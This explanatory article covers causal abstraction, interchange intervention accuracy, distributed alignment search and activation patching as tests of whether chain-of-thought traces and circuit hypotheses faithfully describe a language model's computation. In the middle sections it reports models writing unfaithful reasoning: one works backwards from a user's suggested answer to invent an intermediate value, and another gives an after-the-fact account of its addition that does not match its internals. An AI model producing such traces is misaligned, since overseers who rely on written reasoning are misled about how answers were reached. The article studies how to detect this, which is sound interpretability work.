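# Causal abstraction and interchange interventions as one test of faithfulness for written reasoning and circuit explanations

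## What do a reasoning trace and a circuit hypothesis claim about a model?

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model, made of a few variables and the rules that connect them, accurately describes a much more complicated system. Researchers have used it to study weather patterns and epidemics. In AI research, the system is a neural network, and the simple model is a proposed explanation of what the network does. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) proposes the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer networks into algorithms people can understand. In the theory's standard experiment, the interchange intervention, a researcher runs the network on one input while forcing some internal part into the state it had on another input.

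Causal abstraction might be used to test both the reasoning a language model writes before its answer and a researcher's hypothesis about the model's internal mechanisms. Whether one criterion can judge both kinds of explanation depends on what each implies about the model, which in turn depends on how language models produce text.

### From tokens to text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special characters. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) expresses the probability of a whole text as the product of these next-token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it.

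Inside the model, each token becomes a long list of numbers (a vector), which passes through a stack of layers. The numbers at any point in the stack are the model's activations, or hidden states. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network processes information within each position. Both parts add to the vector instead of replacing it. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), lightly adapted, the vector $h_\ell$ at one position after layer $\ell$ is

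$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

Attention in these models lets a position draw only on earlier positions, so the last position is the only one with access to the whole text so far, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. That text includes the model's own output. Once the model has written "120", later positions can use that token just as they can use a number from the question. But they can also still use the question and the activations the model has computed from it, and the answer may come from those instead.

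### One problem, two explanations

One problem in GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school word problems, is to count the raspberries on a bush that has 6 clusters of 20 fruit and another 67 loose ones. Tan (2023), in *Causal Abstraction for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Arithmetic Word Problems*, gave this problem to PaLM Bison, a Google model, and instructed it to think step by step. Without its filler words, the response was "6 * 20 = 120; 120 + 67 = 187". Text like this, written before the answer, is a reasoning trace, which most of the literature calls a chain of thought. Read as an explanation, it gives two quantities and the operation that produces each.

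A circuit hypothesis is a claim that named parts of a network compute named quantities and pass them on to produce a behaviour. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes the network as a graph, in which the nodes are components such as neurons or attention heads and the edges carry information between them. A circuit is the subgraph that implements the behaviour of interest. An invented circuit hypothesis for the raspberry problem is that the activations at one site in the middle layers hold the product of clusters and fruit per cluster, and a site in a later layer adds the loose fruit.

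Real circuit hypotheses tend to be odder than this. Two accounts of how language models add look little like schoolbook arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59, and found parallel pathways. One estimates the rough size of the sum (somewhere near 92), while another uses something like a memorised table to get the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined three mid-sized models and concluded that the models represent numbers on a generalized helix and manipulate it to add.

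The raspberry trace and the raspberry circuit describe the same arithmetic, but a researcher writes the circuit hypothesis, usually to cover a family of prompts, while the model writes the trace for one prompt. The model then receives the trace as input, but never the hypothesis, so the trace may be part of the process it is supposed to explain.

### Plausibility is cheap

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which people often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and they think a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying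 explanation for an accurate account of how the model reached it.

They therefore conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in evaluating its faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with an explanation does not establish its faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of the input as its supposed reasons, choosing random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that come with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, although every highlight is false by construction.

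The same warning applies to circuit hypotheses. Multiply-then-add is the first method most people would guess for the raspberry problem, so its plausibility is weak evidence that the network uses it. Geiger and colleagues raise this concern when they warn interpretability researchers against "just-so" stories with no connection to a model's internal workings.

Some research already depends on a reasoning trace being a real account of the model's computation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 papers about chain-of-thought methods from April 2024 to June 2025 and used the language model GPT-4o to classify what each one assumed. By that count, 21.7% relied on the trace as such an account, in their main method or in an argument about safety. Among the medical papers, 14 out of 35 did.

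Every explanation simplifies, so Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree. Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that describes a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation. By this definition, a trace can leave out some internal operations but must identify all the causally important factors and how they relate. Researchers often call a trace unfaithful when a hint planted in the prompt changes the answer but the trace doesn't mention the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that such a trace may simply be incomplete, since a compressed account in ordinary language cannot list every influence. This seems right for the raspberry trace, where leaving out how the model retrieved "6 * 20 = 120" does not make the line false. An omission is harder to excuse when the missing factor determined the answer.

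### What a correct answer leaves open

Suppose the model answers 187 and every line of its trace is correct. The model may have used those lines to reach 187, or, as Tan describes, a single process inside the model may have produced both the trace and the answer. In the second case, the hidden states would compute 187 and the written tokens would have no causal effect on it. We can't distinguish the two cases by reading the trace.

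Better accuracy also doesn't show that a model used its trace to reach an answer. Models tend to score higher on arithmetic when they write a trace first, but Tan cites work in which accuracy also rose when researchers prompted models to explain themselves *after* answering, when the explanation could not have caused the answer. Asking for reasoning might therefore improve accuracy in some other way, perhaps by steering the model towards patterns from training data that contain careful solutions.

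*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines faithfulness in two ways, using small synthetic tasks in which a chain runs from a starting expression through a reasoning step to a solution. Under the consistency-based definition, a model is faithful if its chain matches the correct one. The paper calls this definition observational, because a model that meets it may still have written its step as an after-the-fact justification. The stronger, intervention-based definition concerns what happens when the middle step no longer fits the starting expression. At one extreme, which the paper calls skip-step reasoning, the solution depends only on the starting expression, not on the written step.

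Some direct evidence suggests that answer correctness is a poor stand-in for faithfulness. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) scored traces for unfaithfulness, both overall and at the answer step, and found no consistently clear association between either score and answer correctness across its datasets and models. This result depends on the paper's own measure of unfaithfulness, but it agrees with the argument from first principles.

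A trace with a mistake can reveal more than a flawless one about whether the model relied on what it wrote. Barez and colleagues describe a trace that gives a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 in the next step without comment and arrives at the correct perimeter. Using the written 16 would have given the wrong perimeter, so the 13 must have come from somewhere else.

### The use claim and the report claim

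People who call a trace faithful can mean two separate things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The use claim is that the model computes its answer from the written steps in the way they describe. In the raspberry problem, the model would add 67 to the 120 it has written. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a path from prompt to trace to answer, and contrasts it with a shortcut directly from prompt to answer.

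The report claim is that the written steps describe quantities computed in the model's hidden states. If this holds for the raspberry problem, some set of activations holds the product of 6 and 20, and a later set holds the total. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) similarly treats faithfulness as a relation between information moving through the internal states and its gradual expression in the visible text.

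The report claim can be true when the use claim is false. If a model gives its answer first and explains it afterwards, it can't have used the written explanation to reach the answer, but the explanation may still describe exactly what the hidden states did. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the expression (4 + 5) * 3, which it completed with 27. Their analysis showed features for the sum 9 serving as an intermediate result, though the model wrote nothing in between. If the model had then added "4 + 5 = 9, and 9 * 3 = 27", this explanation would have been accurate but would have played no part in producing the answer. A trace written *before* the answer can also play no part if the hidden states have already computed the answer.

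The use claim can also be true when the report claim is false. Suppose the raspberry question ends with a remark that a friend got 187. The model subtracts 67 from 187, writes "6 * 20 = 120", and then adds 67 to the written 120. Changing the written 120 would change the answer, as the trace implies, but the model never multiplied 6 by 20. Lindsey and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Haiku deriving an intermediate step from a suggested answer in this way. The problem required the cosine of 23423, which the model cannot compute directly, followed by a multiplication by 5. The user suggested that the final answer was 4, and the model worked backwards from the 4 and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. Their interventions tested where the 0.8 came from and don't show how far the final answer then relied on it.

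Both claims can be false at once. After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95 to 36 + 59, researchers asked how it had found the sum. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The model wrote this explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have helped produce it, and it did not match the pathways the researchers had found.

The report claim requires only that the description be true. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) requires more for introspection, including that the description causally depend on the state it describes. For example, a model may correctly call itself a transformer because it learned the phrase in training, without inspecting its own architecture. Similarly, a raspberry trace might match the hidden computation only because both resemble the standard solution.

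### Why both explanations predict the results of interventions

An intervention sets one part of a system to a chosen value, leaves the other parts alone, and lets the consequences follow. Millière and Buckner use the philosopher James Woodward's account of causes, in which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while everything else stays fixed. They also explain why observation is not enough. If someone dropped block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond uses the word. Likewise, a classifier that can read "120" off a model's activations shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to get to 187.

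The intervention on the trace is an edit to its text. Tan changed the 120 in PaLM Bison's response to 206, cut off everything after that sentence, and let the model continue. If the use claim is true, the model should add 67 to 206 and answer 273. If a hidden process settles the answer regardless of the text, the answer should stay at 187. The model answered 273. This is only one edit to one trace, but it provides evidence about use that rereading the original could not. It does not show whether any hidden state held the product of 6 and 20.

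To test the circuit hypothesis, we intervene on activations. We give the model a second question, about a bush with 2 clusters of 103 raspberries, and record the activations at the site that supposedly holds the product. We then rerun the original question, replacing the activations at that site with the recorded ones. The hypothesis predicts 273 again. An answer of 187 would be evidence against the site having its hypothesized role. Lindsey and colleagues ran roughly this kind of experiment on a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California, which they had identified from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model's output changed from Austin to Sacramento.

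The two raspberry predictions agree because the same pair of equations lies behind both explanations:

$$\text{product} = \text{clusters} \times \text{fruit per cluster}, \qquad \text{total} = \text{product} + \text{loose fruit}.$$

Both claims predict that if the product is set to 206 and the loose fruit stays at 67, the total will be 273. They differ in whether they place the product in the written text or in a set of activations. Because they make the same kind of prediction, it is reasonable to try a single test on both. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires that any check on an explanation be able to refute it, and a test of this prediction meets that requirement. The claim that a trace reports the model's hidden computation takes its wording from the trace, but testing it requires an experiment on activations, because editing the text cannot reveal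 whether the hidden states ever computed what the text describes.

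## When does a simple causal model count as a true description of a network?

The two raspberry equations form a causal model in the strict sense that Geiger and colleagues use. Their definition requires a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and a mechanism for each, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of others. With $c$ clusters, $f$ fruit per cluster and $l$ loose fruit as the inputs, the mechanisms for the product $m$ and the total $t$ are

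$$m = c \times f, \qquad t = m + l.$$

Once the inputs have values, the equations have exactly one solution.

A hard intervention replaces the mechanism of one or more variables with a constant. When we set the product to 206 earlier and got 273, we replaced the first equation with $m = 206$. The inputs stayed at 6 and 20, even though $m$ was no longer their product. A different bush, with 2 clusters of 103 berries, would also give 273, but using it would change the inputs as well as the product, so it couldn't show which of them the total depends on.

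A neural network fits the same definition. Each activation is a variable, and the network's weights and functions supply the mechanisms. There are far too many variables and mechanisms for a person to follow, but all of them can be inspected. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and set a network's activations with perfect accuracy, which nobody can do with the weather or an economy. Their version of the theory leaves out probability, so a language model's output has to be defined as something its input fully determines, such as its most probable answer.

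The network is the low-level model, $L$, and the explanation is the high-level model, $H$. For $H$ to be true of $L$, interventions should have the same effects in both. But the two models share no variables, since no single activation in the network is "the product".

### Two routes to the same state

This problem first came up outside AI. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) sets out when a detailed causal model and a coarser one agree about the effects of interventions. As a cautionary example, it describes how medical researchers once took total blood cholesterol to be a cause of heart disease and put patients on diets that raised or lowered it. Some trials found that a higher total increased heart disease, and others found that it reduced it. The total adds together two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, and the current consensus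 is that LDL raises the risk while HDL lowers it. Raising the total therefore has no single effect on heart disease, even though the total is easy to measure, because two diets can raise it by the same amount and have opposite effects.

Rubenstein and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition they call exact transformation, which requires two procedures to give the same result. In the first, we intervene on the detailed model, work out the consequences, and translate the resulting state into the coarse model's terms. In the second, we translate the intervention first, then apply it to the coarse model and work out the consequences there. With a heated gas, for instance, tracking every particle and then averaging should give the same temperature and pressure as reasoning about temperature and pressure directly.

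Geiger and colleagues write $\tau$ for the translation of states and $\omega$ for the translation of interventions, and put the condition in one equation:

$$\tau\big(\text{Solve}(L_i)\big) = \text{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

Here $L_i$ is the low-level model under intervention $i$, and Solve gives the resulting values of all the model's variables. The equation must hold for every intervention that $\omega$ can translate.

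How strict this test is depends on which interventions it includes. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) shows this with an extreme case, in which any two unrelated models each have fixed external conditions and the only intervention allowed is doing nothing. The translation maps every state of one model to the single state that the other is in. Intervening before translating then gives the same result as translating before intervening. This holds in both directions, so each model passes as an exact transformation of the other.

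Beckers and Halpern responded with a series of stricter definitions. The agreement must hold whatever the probabilities of the external conditions. The translation of interventions must follow from the translation of states, so that nobody can choose it separately to make the models agree. In a strong abstraction, every possible high-level intervention must also have a low-level counterpart. The strictest definition, constructive abstraction, adds that each high-level variable must summarise its own separate cluster of low-level variables. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes this as perhaps the paradigmatic notion in the field, and as particularly useful for AI models. Beckers and Halpern suspected that the clustering requirement adds almost nothing to a strong abstraction, but *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that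 don't meet it.

### What an alignment contains

Geiger and colleagues build constructive abstraction on an alignment, which consists of a partition $\Pi$ of the low-level variables and a family of value maps $\pi$. The partition gives each high-level variable $X$ its own cell $\Pi_X$ and puts the variables the explanation ignores into a leftover cell, $\Pi_\bot$. Each map $\pi_X$ converts a state of $\Pi_X$ into a value of $X$.

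For the raspberry model, the cell for $m$ might contain a few hundred activations in the middle layers. Its value map would assign 120 to one pattern across those activations and 206 to another. A value map doesn't have to cover every pattern, since many may not correspond to any number.

The alignment determines how we translate both states and interventions. We translate a state of the network by applying each cell's value map, and we translate an intervention the same way, provided that it sets whole cells. For example, Beckers and Halpern describe a model of 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the high-level variables are the number of yes votes in each group. Setting all 33 votes in a group translates to setting that group's count, but setting one person's vote has no high-level equivalent because it does not determine the count.

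$H$ is a constructive abstraction of $L$ under an alignment if the two-route equation holds for every intervention that the alignment can translate. Because this definition depends on the alignment, a claim such as "the network multiplies and then adds" is neither true nor false until someone specifies where in the network the product is and how to read it.

Neurons rarely divide neatly into groups that each match one variable in the causal model, because a single neuron often helps to represent several concepts. Geiger and colleagues therefore re-express the activations in new coordinates, without losing information, and group those coordinates instead. In one of their small examples, two hidden neurons carry two true/false values along axes rotated 20 degrees from the neurons' own axes. Neither neuron matches either value, but reversing the rotation gives one coordinate for each. In real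 networks, researchers usually have to learn a suitable rotation from data.

### Dropping and merging

Every alignment, however complicated, breaks down into three operations, as Geiger and colleagues prove:

- Marginalization drops variables and links their causes directly to their effects.
- A variable merge turns a cluster of variables into one variable, whose value is the full list of the old values.
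- A value merge treats several values of a variable as the same value.

Their worked example is a tiny network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It has three hidden neurons. The first, $y_1$, holds $x_1 - x_2$ if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The second, $y_2$, does the same for $x_2 - x_1$, and the third holds $x_1 + x_2$. The output is half the sum of all three. To simplify the network, we drop the third neuron, so that the output depends directly on $x_1$ and $x_2$, and merge $y_1$ and $y_2$ into a pair. Then we merge the pair's values into one bit that records whether $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$. The simplified model compares the two numbers and returns the larger, which is the algorithm most people would write.

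Geiger and colleagues present this final model as a constructive abstraction of the network. It gives the right answer for every input, but its last step fails by their own definition once we intervene on the hidden pair. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 3, and we set the pair to 8 and 0, its values for inputs 10 and 2. The bit now indicates that the first number is larger, so the simple algorithm returns 1. The network returns half of $8 + 0 + 1 + 3$, which is 6, because its output depends on the size of the difference, which the bit does not record.

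The merge repeats the cholesterol mistake by giving the same label to low-level states with different effects. Beckers and Halpern warn more generally against replacing three variables with their sum when settings with equal sums lead to different outcomes.

A causal model can also keep too many distinctions. Geiger and colleagues cite the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. If we say the bird pecked because the target was crimson, we wrongly suggest that it would have ignored a scarlet one. Merging the shades into "red" gives a better causal explanation.

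Dropping variables is safer than merging values, but the resulting model can be a correct abstraction and still leave out nearly everything we wanted to know. For example, if we drop $m$ from the raspberry model, we get $t = c \times f + l$, which is true of any network that answers raspberry questions correctly, however it does so.

### Borrowing values from another run

To test whether a cell holds the product, we need to set it to some other product. Nobody knows in advance what pattern of activations stands for 150. An interchange intervention gets around this by letting the network produce the pattern itself. For a causal model $M$, a base input $b$, a source input $s$ and a set of variables $X$, the procedure has two steps:

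$$x_s = \text{Proj}_X\big(\text{Solve}(M_s)\big), \qquad \text{then compute } \text{Solve}\big(M_{b\,\cup\,x_s}\big).$$

Here $\text{Proj}_X$ picks out the values of $X$ from the source run, and the second step holds $X$ at those values during the base run. Researchers perform this intervention in the high-level model, where $X$ is a variable such as $m$, and in the network, where $X$ is the matching cell. Then they compare the outputs.

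Geiger and colleagues start with the partition and an agreed interpretation of the inputs, then use the two models to derive the value maps. If the algorithm computes $m = 150$ for some question, then whatever pattern appears in the cell for $m$ when the network processes that question counts as 150. The abstraction can fail before any swap takes place. Two questions might produce the same pattern in the cell even though the algorithm computes different products for them, and that pattern would then need two meanings. Patterns that no input produces in the cell get no meaning, so the test does not cover them.

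### Two ways to count the raspberries

Algorithm A, which we have been using, multiplies before it adds the loose fruit. Algorithm B starts with the loose fruit, adds every cluster but one, and then adds the last cluster. For the original bush, B first computes $n = 67 + 5 \times 20 = 167$ and then adds 20. The source input for the swap is a bush with 5 clusters of 30 berries and 10 loose berries.

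| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate value | $m = c \times f$ | $n = l + (c - 1) \times f$ |
| Answer | $m + l$ | $n + f$ |
| Base run: 6 clusters of 20, 67 loose | $m = 120$, answer 187 | $n = 167$, answer 187 |
| Source run: 5 clusters of 30, 10 loose | $m = 150$, answer 160 | $n = 130$, answer 160 |
| Base run with the source's intermediate value | $150 + 67 = 217$ | $130 + 20 = 150$ |

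Both algorithms compute $c \times f + l$ for every bush, so we can't tell them apart by asking ordinary questions, however many we ask. Explanation methods that look only at inputs and outputs have the same limitation. LIME, a popular example, fits a simple model to a network's behaviour near a single input, so it gives the same explanation for any two networks that behave identically. Geiger and colleagues object that such methods reveal nothing meaningful about the causal structure between input and output.

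The swap does distinguish A from B. If we replace the activations at a site and the network answers 217, that is evidence that the site holds $m$ and the network uses it as A does. An answer of 150 favours B. If the answer stays at 187, the swap had no effect on the output. An answer of 160, the source's own answer, suggests that the site carries the finished total or everything needed to compute it. A result that doesn't match an algorithm's prediction counts against that algorithm only at that site, because the network might still run it elsewhere.

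Some swaps don't help. Suppose the source bush has 77 loose berries instead of 10. A still predicts $150 + 67 = 217$. For B, $n$ is now $77 + 4 \times 30 = 197$, and adding 20 gives 217 as well. In general, with subscripts for base and source, A's prediction exceeds B's by

$$(l_b - f_b) - (l_s - f_s).$$

When the gap between loose fruit and fruit per cluster is the same for both bushes, the predictions coincide.

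### From a yes-or-no condition to a score

A single exception is enough to make constructive abstraction fail, but scientists don't usually hold their models to that standard. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) therefore defines abstraction as a matter of degree. Its examples include the ideal gas law, which is inaccurate for real gases but very useful, and a model of El Niño that reduces maps of wind and sea temperature over the Pacific to two variables and predicts outcomes only approximately.

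In the general version of Geiger and colleagues, a degree of abstraction depends on three choices: a way of comparing the two models' results, a probability distribution $P$ over interventions, and a statistic that condenses the comparisons into one number. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is what we get by asking only whether the outputs match, and taking the average:

$$\text{IIA}\big(H, L, (\Pi, \pi)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\text{Proj}_{\text{out}}(\tau_\pi(\text{Solve}(L_i))) = \text{Proj}_{\text{out}}(\text{Solve}(H_{\omega_\pi(i)}))\big]\Big].$$

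The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}$ means the average over interventions drawn from $P$. For each one, we intervene on the network and translate its output, make the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and score 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. $\text{Proj}_{\text{out}}$ picks out the output, and the subscript $\pi$ means that we use the alignment to translate both the network's output and the intervention.

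Ordinary accuracy is a special case of IIA. If the source input is always the same as the base input, each swap replaces the activations with identical ones and so changes nothing. IIA is then the share of inputs on which the network gives the algorithm's answer, so a network that solves every raspberry problem scores 100% for both A and B. The score can drop when the source and base inputs differ, and Stanford AI Lab reports that models can have perfect behavioural accuracy but imperfect IIA.

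The IIA score depends on $P$, which is easy to forget because $P$ is not among IIA's arguments. Suppose a network runs algorithm B, and a researcher tests the hypothesis that the site holding $n$ holds A's product. This false hypothesis scores 100% if the base and source in every pair have the same gap between loose fruit and fruit per cluster, and 0% if the gap differs within every pair. A mixture of pairs can give any score in between, for the same network, site and hypothesis.

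Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is an average, so it depends on the distribution of interventions and is hard to interpret when that distribution isn't reported. Beckers and Halpern raised a stronger form of this problem about unrelated models, where too few interventions left the high-level model unconstrained. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) avoids their problem in its own framework by requiring agreement regardless of the probabilities.

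The average can also hide rare failures. An algorithm that fails on 1 intervention in 10,000 has an IIA of 99.99%. Beckers and colleagues instead take the largest discrepancy over all interventions, so that one failure would determine the result. Geiger and colleagues say the choice depends on the application, and note that safety may require a perfectly faithful interpretation on some kinds of input.

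### The score of a site that does nothing

Raspberry totals can take many values, so a wrong hypothesis rarely gets the right answer by luck. This changes when the output is only true or false. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the theory with the hierarchical equality task, in which a network sees two pairs of shapes. The answer is true if both pairs match or neither does, and false if only one does. A triangle and a triangle followed by two squares gives true, and so does a triangle and a square followed by a pentagon and a triangle. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

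$$Y_1 = [\text{first pair matches}], \qquad Y_2 = [\text{second pair matches}], \qquad Z = [Y_1 = Y_2].$$

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to implement this algorithm. They matched four neurons in its first hidden layer to $Y_1$ and the other four to $Y_2$. Three shapes in four positions give 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 combinations of base and source for a swap of either variable. Swapping both variables from separate sources gives 531,441 combinations. They report that they used code to confirm the abstraction for all these interventions.

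Now suppose a researcher picks the wrong site for $Y_1$, and nothing at that site affects the output. Every swap leaves the network's answer as it was. The algorithm, however, predicts a new answer whenever $Y_1$ differs between source and base, because changing one side of an equality test always reverses the result. The inert site therefore gets a point each time $Y_1$ happens to have the same value in both inputs. If $Y_1$ is true for a proportion $p$ of inputs, and the researcher draws base and source independently, its score is

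$$p^2 + (1 - p)^2.$$

This is the inert-site floor, the IIA of a site where intervening changes nothing, assuming the network answers correctly when nobody intervenes. With $p = 1/2$ the floor is 50%, and it rises when the variable is unbalanced. If the researcher draws each of the three shapes at random, a pair matches only a third of the time, and the floor is 5/9, or about 56%. If 90% of first pairs match, an inert site scores 82%, which would look respectable to anyone who had not worked out the floor.

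For any task that the network solves correctly, the floor is the share of interventions that leave the algorithm's output unchanged. In the raspberry problem, swapping $m$ leaves the total unchanged only if the source bush also has 120 berries in its clusters. That hardly ever happens when the numbers vary, so the floor is close to zero. An IIA of 50% would therefore be substantial evidence about a site in the raspberry problem but no evidence about a site in the balanced equality task.

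A researcher can lower the floor to zero by using only pairs for which the algorithm predicts a changed answer. But in the equality task, a site where *any* swap reversed the answer would then score 100%, even though it would also reverse answers that should have stayed the same.

A score of 50% doesn't show that a site is inert, because a site with complete control over the output can get the same score as one with no influence on it. Suppose a site holds the finished answer, $Z$. After a swap, the network gives the source's answer, which matches the algorithm's prediction whenever $Y_2$ is the same in both inputs. With a balanced $Y_2$, that happens half the time.

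### Between the floor and 100%

Suppose the site for $Y_1$ scores 75% in the balanced task. An inert site scores only on pairs where the algorithm predicts no change, and those pairs can contribute at most 50%. Any higher score must include pairs where the answer changed when the algorithm predicted it would. So, allowing for sampling error, a score above 50% is evidence that the site influences the output, at least partly in the predicted way.

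The score doesn't show which kinds of pairs the network gets wrong. The network might be right on every pair where the answer should stay the same but on only half of those where it should change, as would happen if swaps took effect for only half of the base inputs. Or it might be right on every pair where the answer should change but on only half of the others, because the site also carries something the algorithm leaves out. Both cases give a score of 75%, and reporting the two groups of pairs separately would distinguish them. Neither case shows that the algorithm is 75% true or that the site holds three quarters of the variable.

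A score of 100% means the outputs matched on every intervention in the sample. It doesn't make the algorithm the only correct description, since a coarser model that leaves out $Y_1$ may be equally true of the network, and a rival algorithm may predict the same outputs for the chosen pairs. The score is also weak evidence if the researcher could choose the alignment freely, because almost any algorithm can be made to fit when the value maps are unrestricted.

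## How is a circuit hypothesis tested with interchange interventions?

Children learn to add 17 and 25 by adding the ones digits, writing down the 2 and carrying the 1. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, tested whether language models also carry the 1. The test follows every step of the standard procedure for interchange interventions.

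The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a causal model. Here the inputs are the tens and ones digits of the two numbers, $x_{10}, x_1$ and $y_{10}, y_1$, and the only intermediate variable is the carry, $k$. It equals 1 if $x_1 + y_1$ is at least 10, and 0 otherwise. The answer then has two parts:

$$\text{ones digit} = (x_1 + y_1) \bmod 10, \qquad \text{leading digits} = x_{10} + y_{10} + k.$$

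The next step is to choose candidate sites. In a language model, a site is a layer, a token position, and a choice of coordinates within the vector there. Mueller and colleagues tried two positions in each layer, the end of the second number and the end of the prompt. They defined positions by role because the number of tokens varies from prompt to prompt.

The researcher then chooses pairs of inputs, such as 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source. The source has no carry, so fixing $k$ to its source value should change the base answer from 42 to 32. To check this, the researcher runs the network on 30 + 47, copies the activations at the site into a run on 17 + 25, and reads the answer. An answer of 32 counts as a match. The network is unlikely to produce 32 by accident, since its ordinary answers to the two inputs are 42 and 77. The IIA is the share of matches over many pairs.

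Some pairs are less informative. Half of the benchmark's addition pairs are random, and in about half of those the carry is the same in both inputs, so the hypothesis predicts no change. The other half are special pairs, such as 17 + 75 with 11 + 71, for which the answer should always change. A site that has no effect on the answer would therefore score about 25%. However, 17 + 75 without its carry gives 82, which is also the correct answer to 11 + 71, so a site that transfers the source's finished answer gets this pair right without encoding the carry. If all the special pairs work this way, such a site could score about 50% overall.

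Mueller and colleagues also discard any pair in which the model answers the base or source input incorrectly. This makes it easy to calculate the score that a site with no effect would get, but the score doesn't cover how the model makes mistakes.

Copying activations from a real run matters because researchers who steer a network by pushing its activations to made-up values can learn how to control it without learning how it reasons. Geiger and colleagues point out that steering might work through a part of the network that never varies between inputs. An interchange intervention on that part would do nothing, since the base and source values would be identical.

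### Learning which coordinates to swap

The carry may not have any neurons to itself. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore trains a change of coordinates. Suppose the vector at the site, $h$, has $n$ numbers. DAS learns an $n \times n$ orthogonal matrix $Q$, which rotates or reflects the space without changing any lengths or angles, and assigns the first $d$ new coordinates to the high-level variable. The intervention converts the base and source vectors to the new coordinates, copies those $d$ values from source to base, and converts back. If $Q_d$ is the first $d$ columns of $Q$, the result is

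$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + Q_d Q_d^\top (h_s - h_b).$$

For example, suppose a site has two neurons and the variable lies along the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. Along this direction, the base vector $(2, 1)$ has the value 2 and the source vector $(3, 4)$ has the value 5. The swap replaces the 2 with 5 by moving the base vector 3 units along the direction, to $(3.8, 3.4)$. This changes both neurons, but the coordinate at right angles to the direction is still $-1$, so the swap doesn't affect whatever the network stores there.

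The network's weights stay fixed during training. For each training pair, the causal model determines what the output should be after the swap, and DAS adjusts $Q$ to raise the probability the network assigns to that output. DAS therefore succeeds only if the swap changes the network's output as predicted, whereas a classifier only has to read the variable from the activations.

$Q$ is trained to fit the hypothesis, so its score on the training pairs is a poor test of the hypothesis. Researchers therefore score the trained $Q$ on held-out pairs. The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues has separate training and validation sets and two test sets, one of them private. A good held-out score shows that the coordinates work beyond the examples used to find them, but how impressive the fit is also depends on the map's flexibility.

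### What patching experiments assume

Many circuit studies never write down a high-level model. Geiger and colleagues show that their experiments still test one, usually a very small one.

In activation patching, the researcher changes a component's activations and watches the output. The term covers replacing them with zeros or noise as well as with values from another run, and only the last of these is an interchange intervention. Mediation analysis, which often uses patching, compares two effects on the output $Y$:

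$$\text{total} = Y(\text{source}) - Y(\text{base}), \qquad \text{indirect} = Y(\text{base, with component from source}) - Y(\text{base}).$$

If the two are always equal, the component is a complete mediator. The high-level model is then a chain, input → component → output, with no other route from input to output.

The raspberry problem shows how this differs from testing for a named variable. With the earlier source bush of 5 clusters of 30 and 10 loose berries, the total effect is $160 - 187 = -27$. If a site holds the product and does exactly what algorithm A requires, swapping it gives 217, an indirect effect of $+30$. The site fails as a complete mediator because the number of loose berries reaches the answer by another route. The whole vector at the last position after the last layer always passes, since the model computes the next token from that vector alone.

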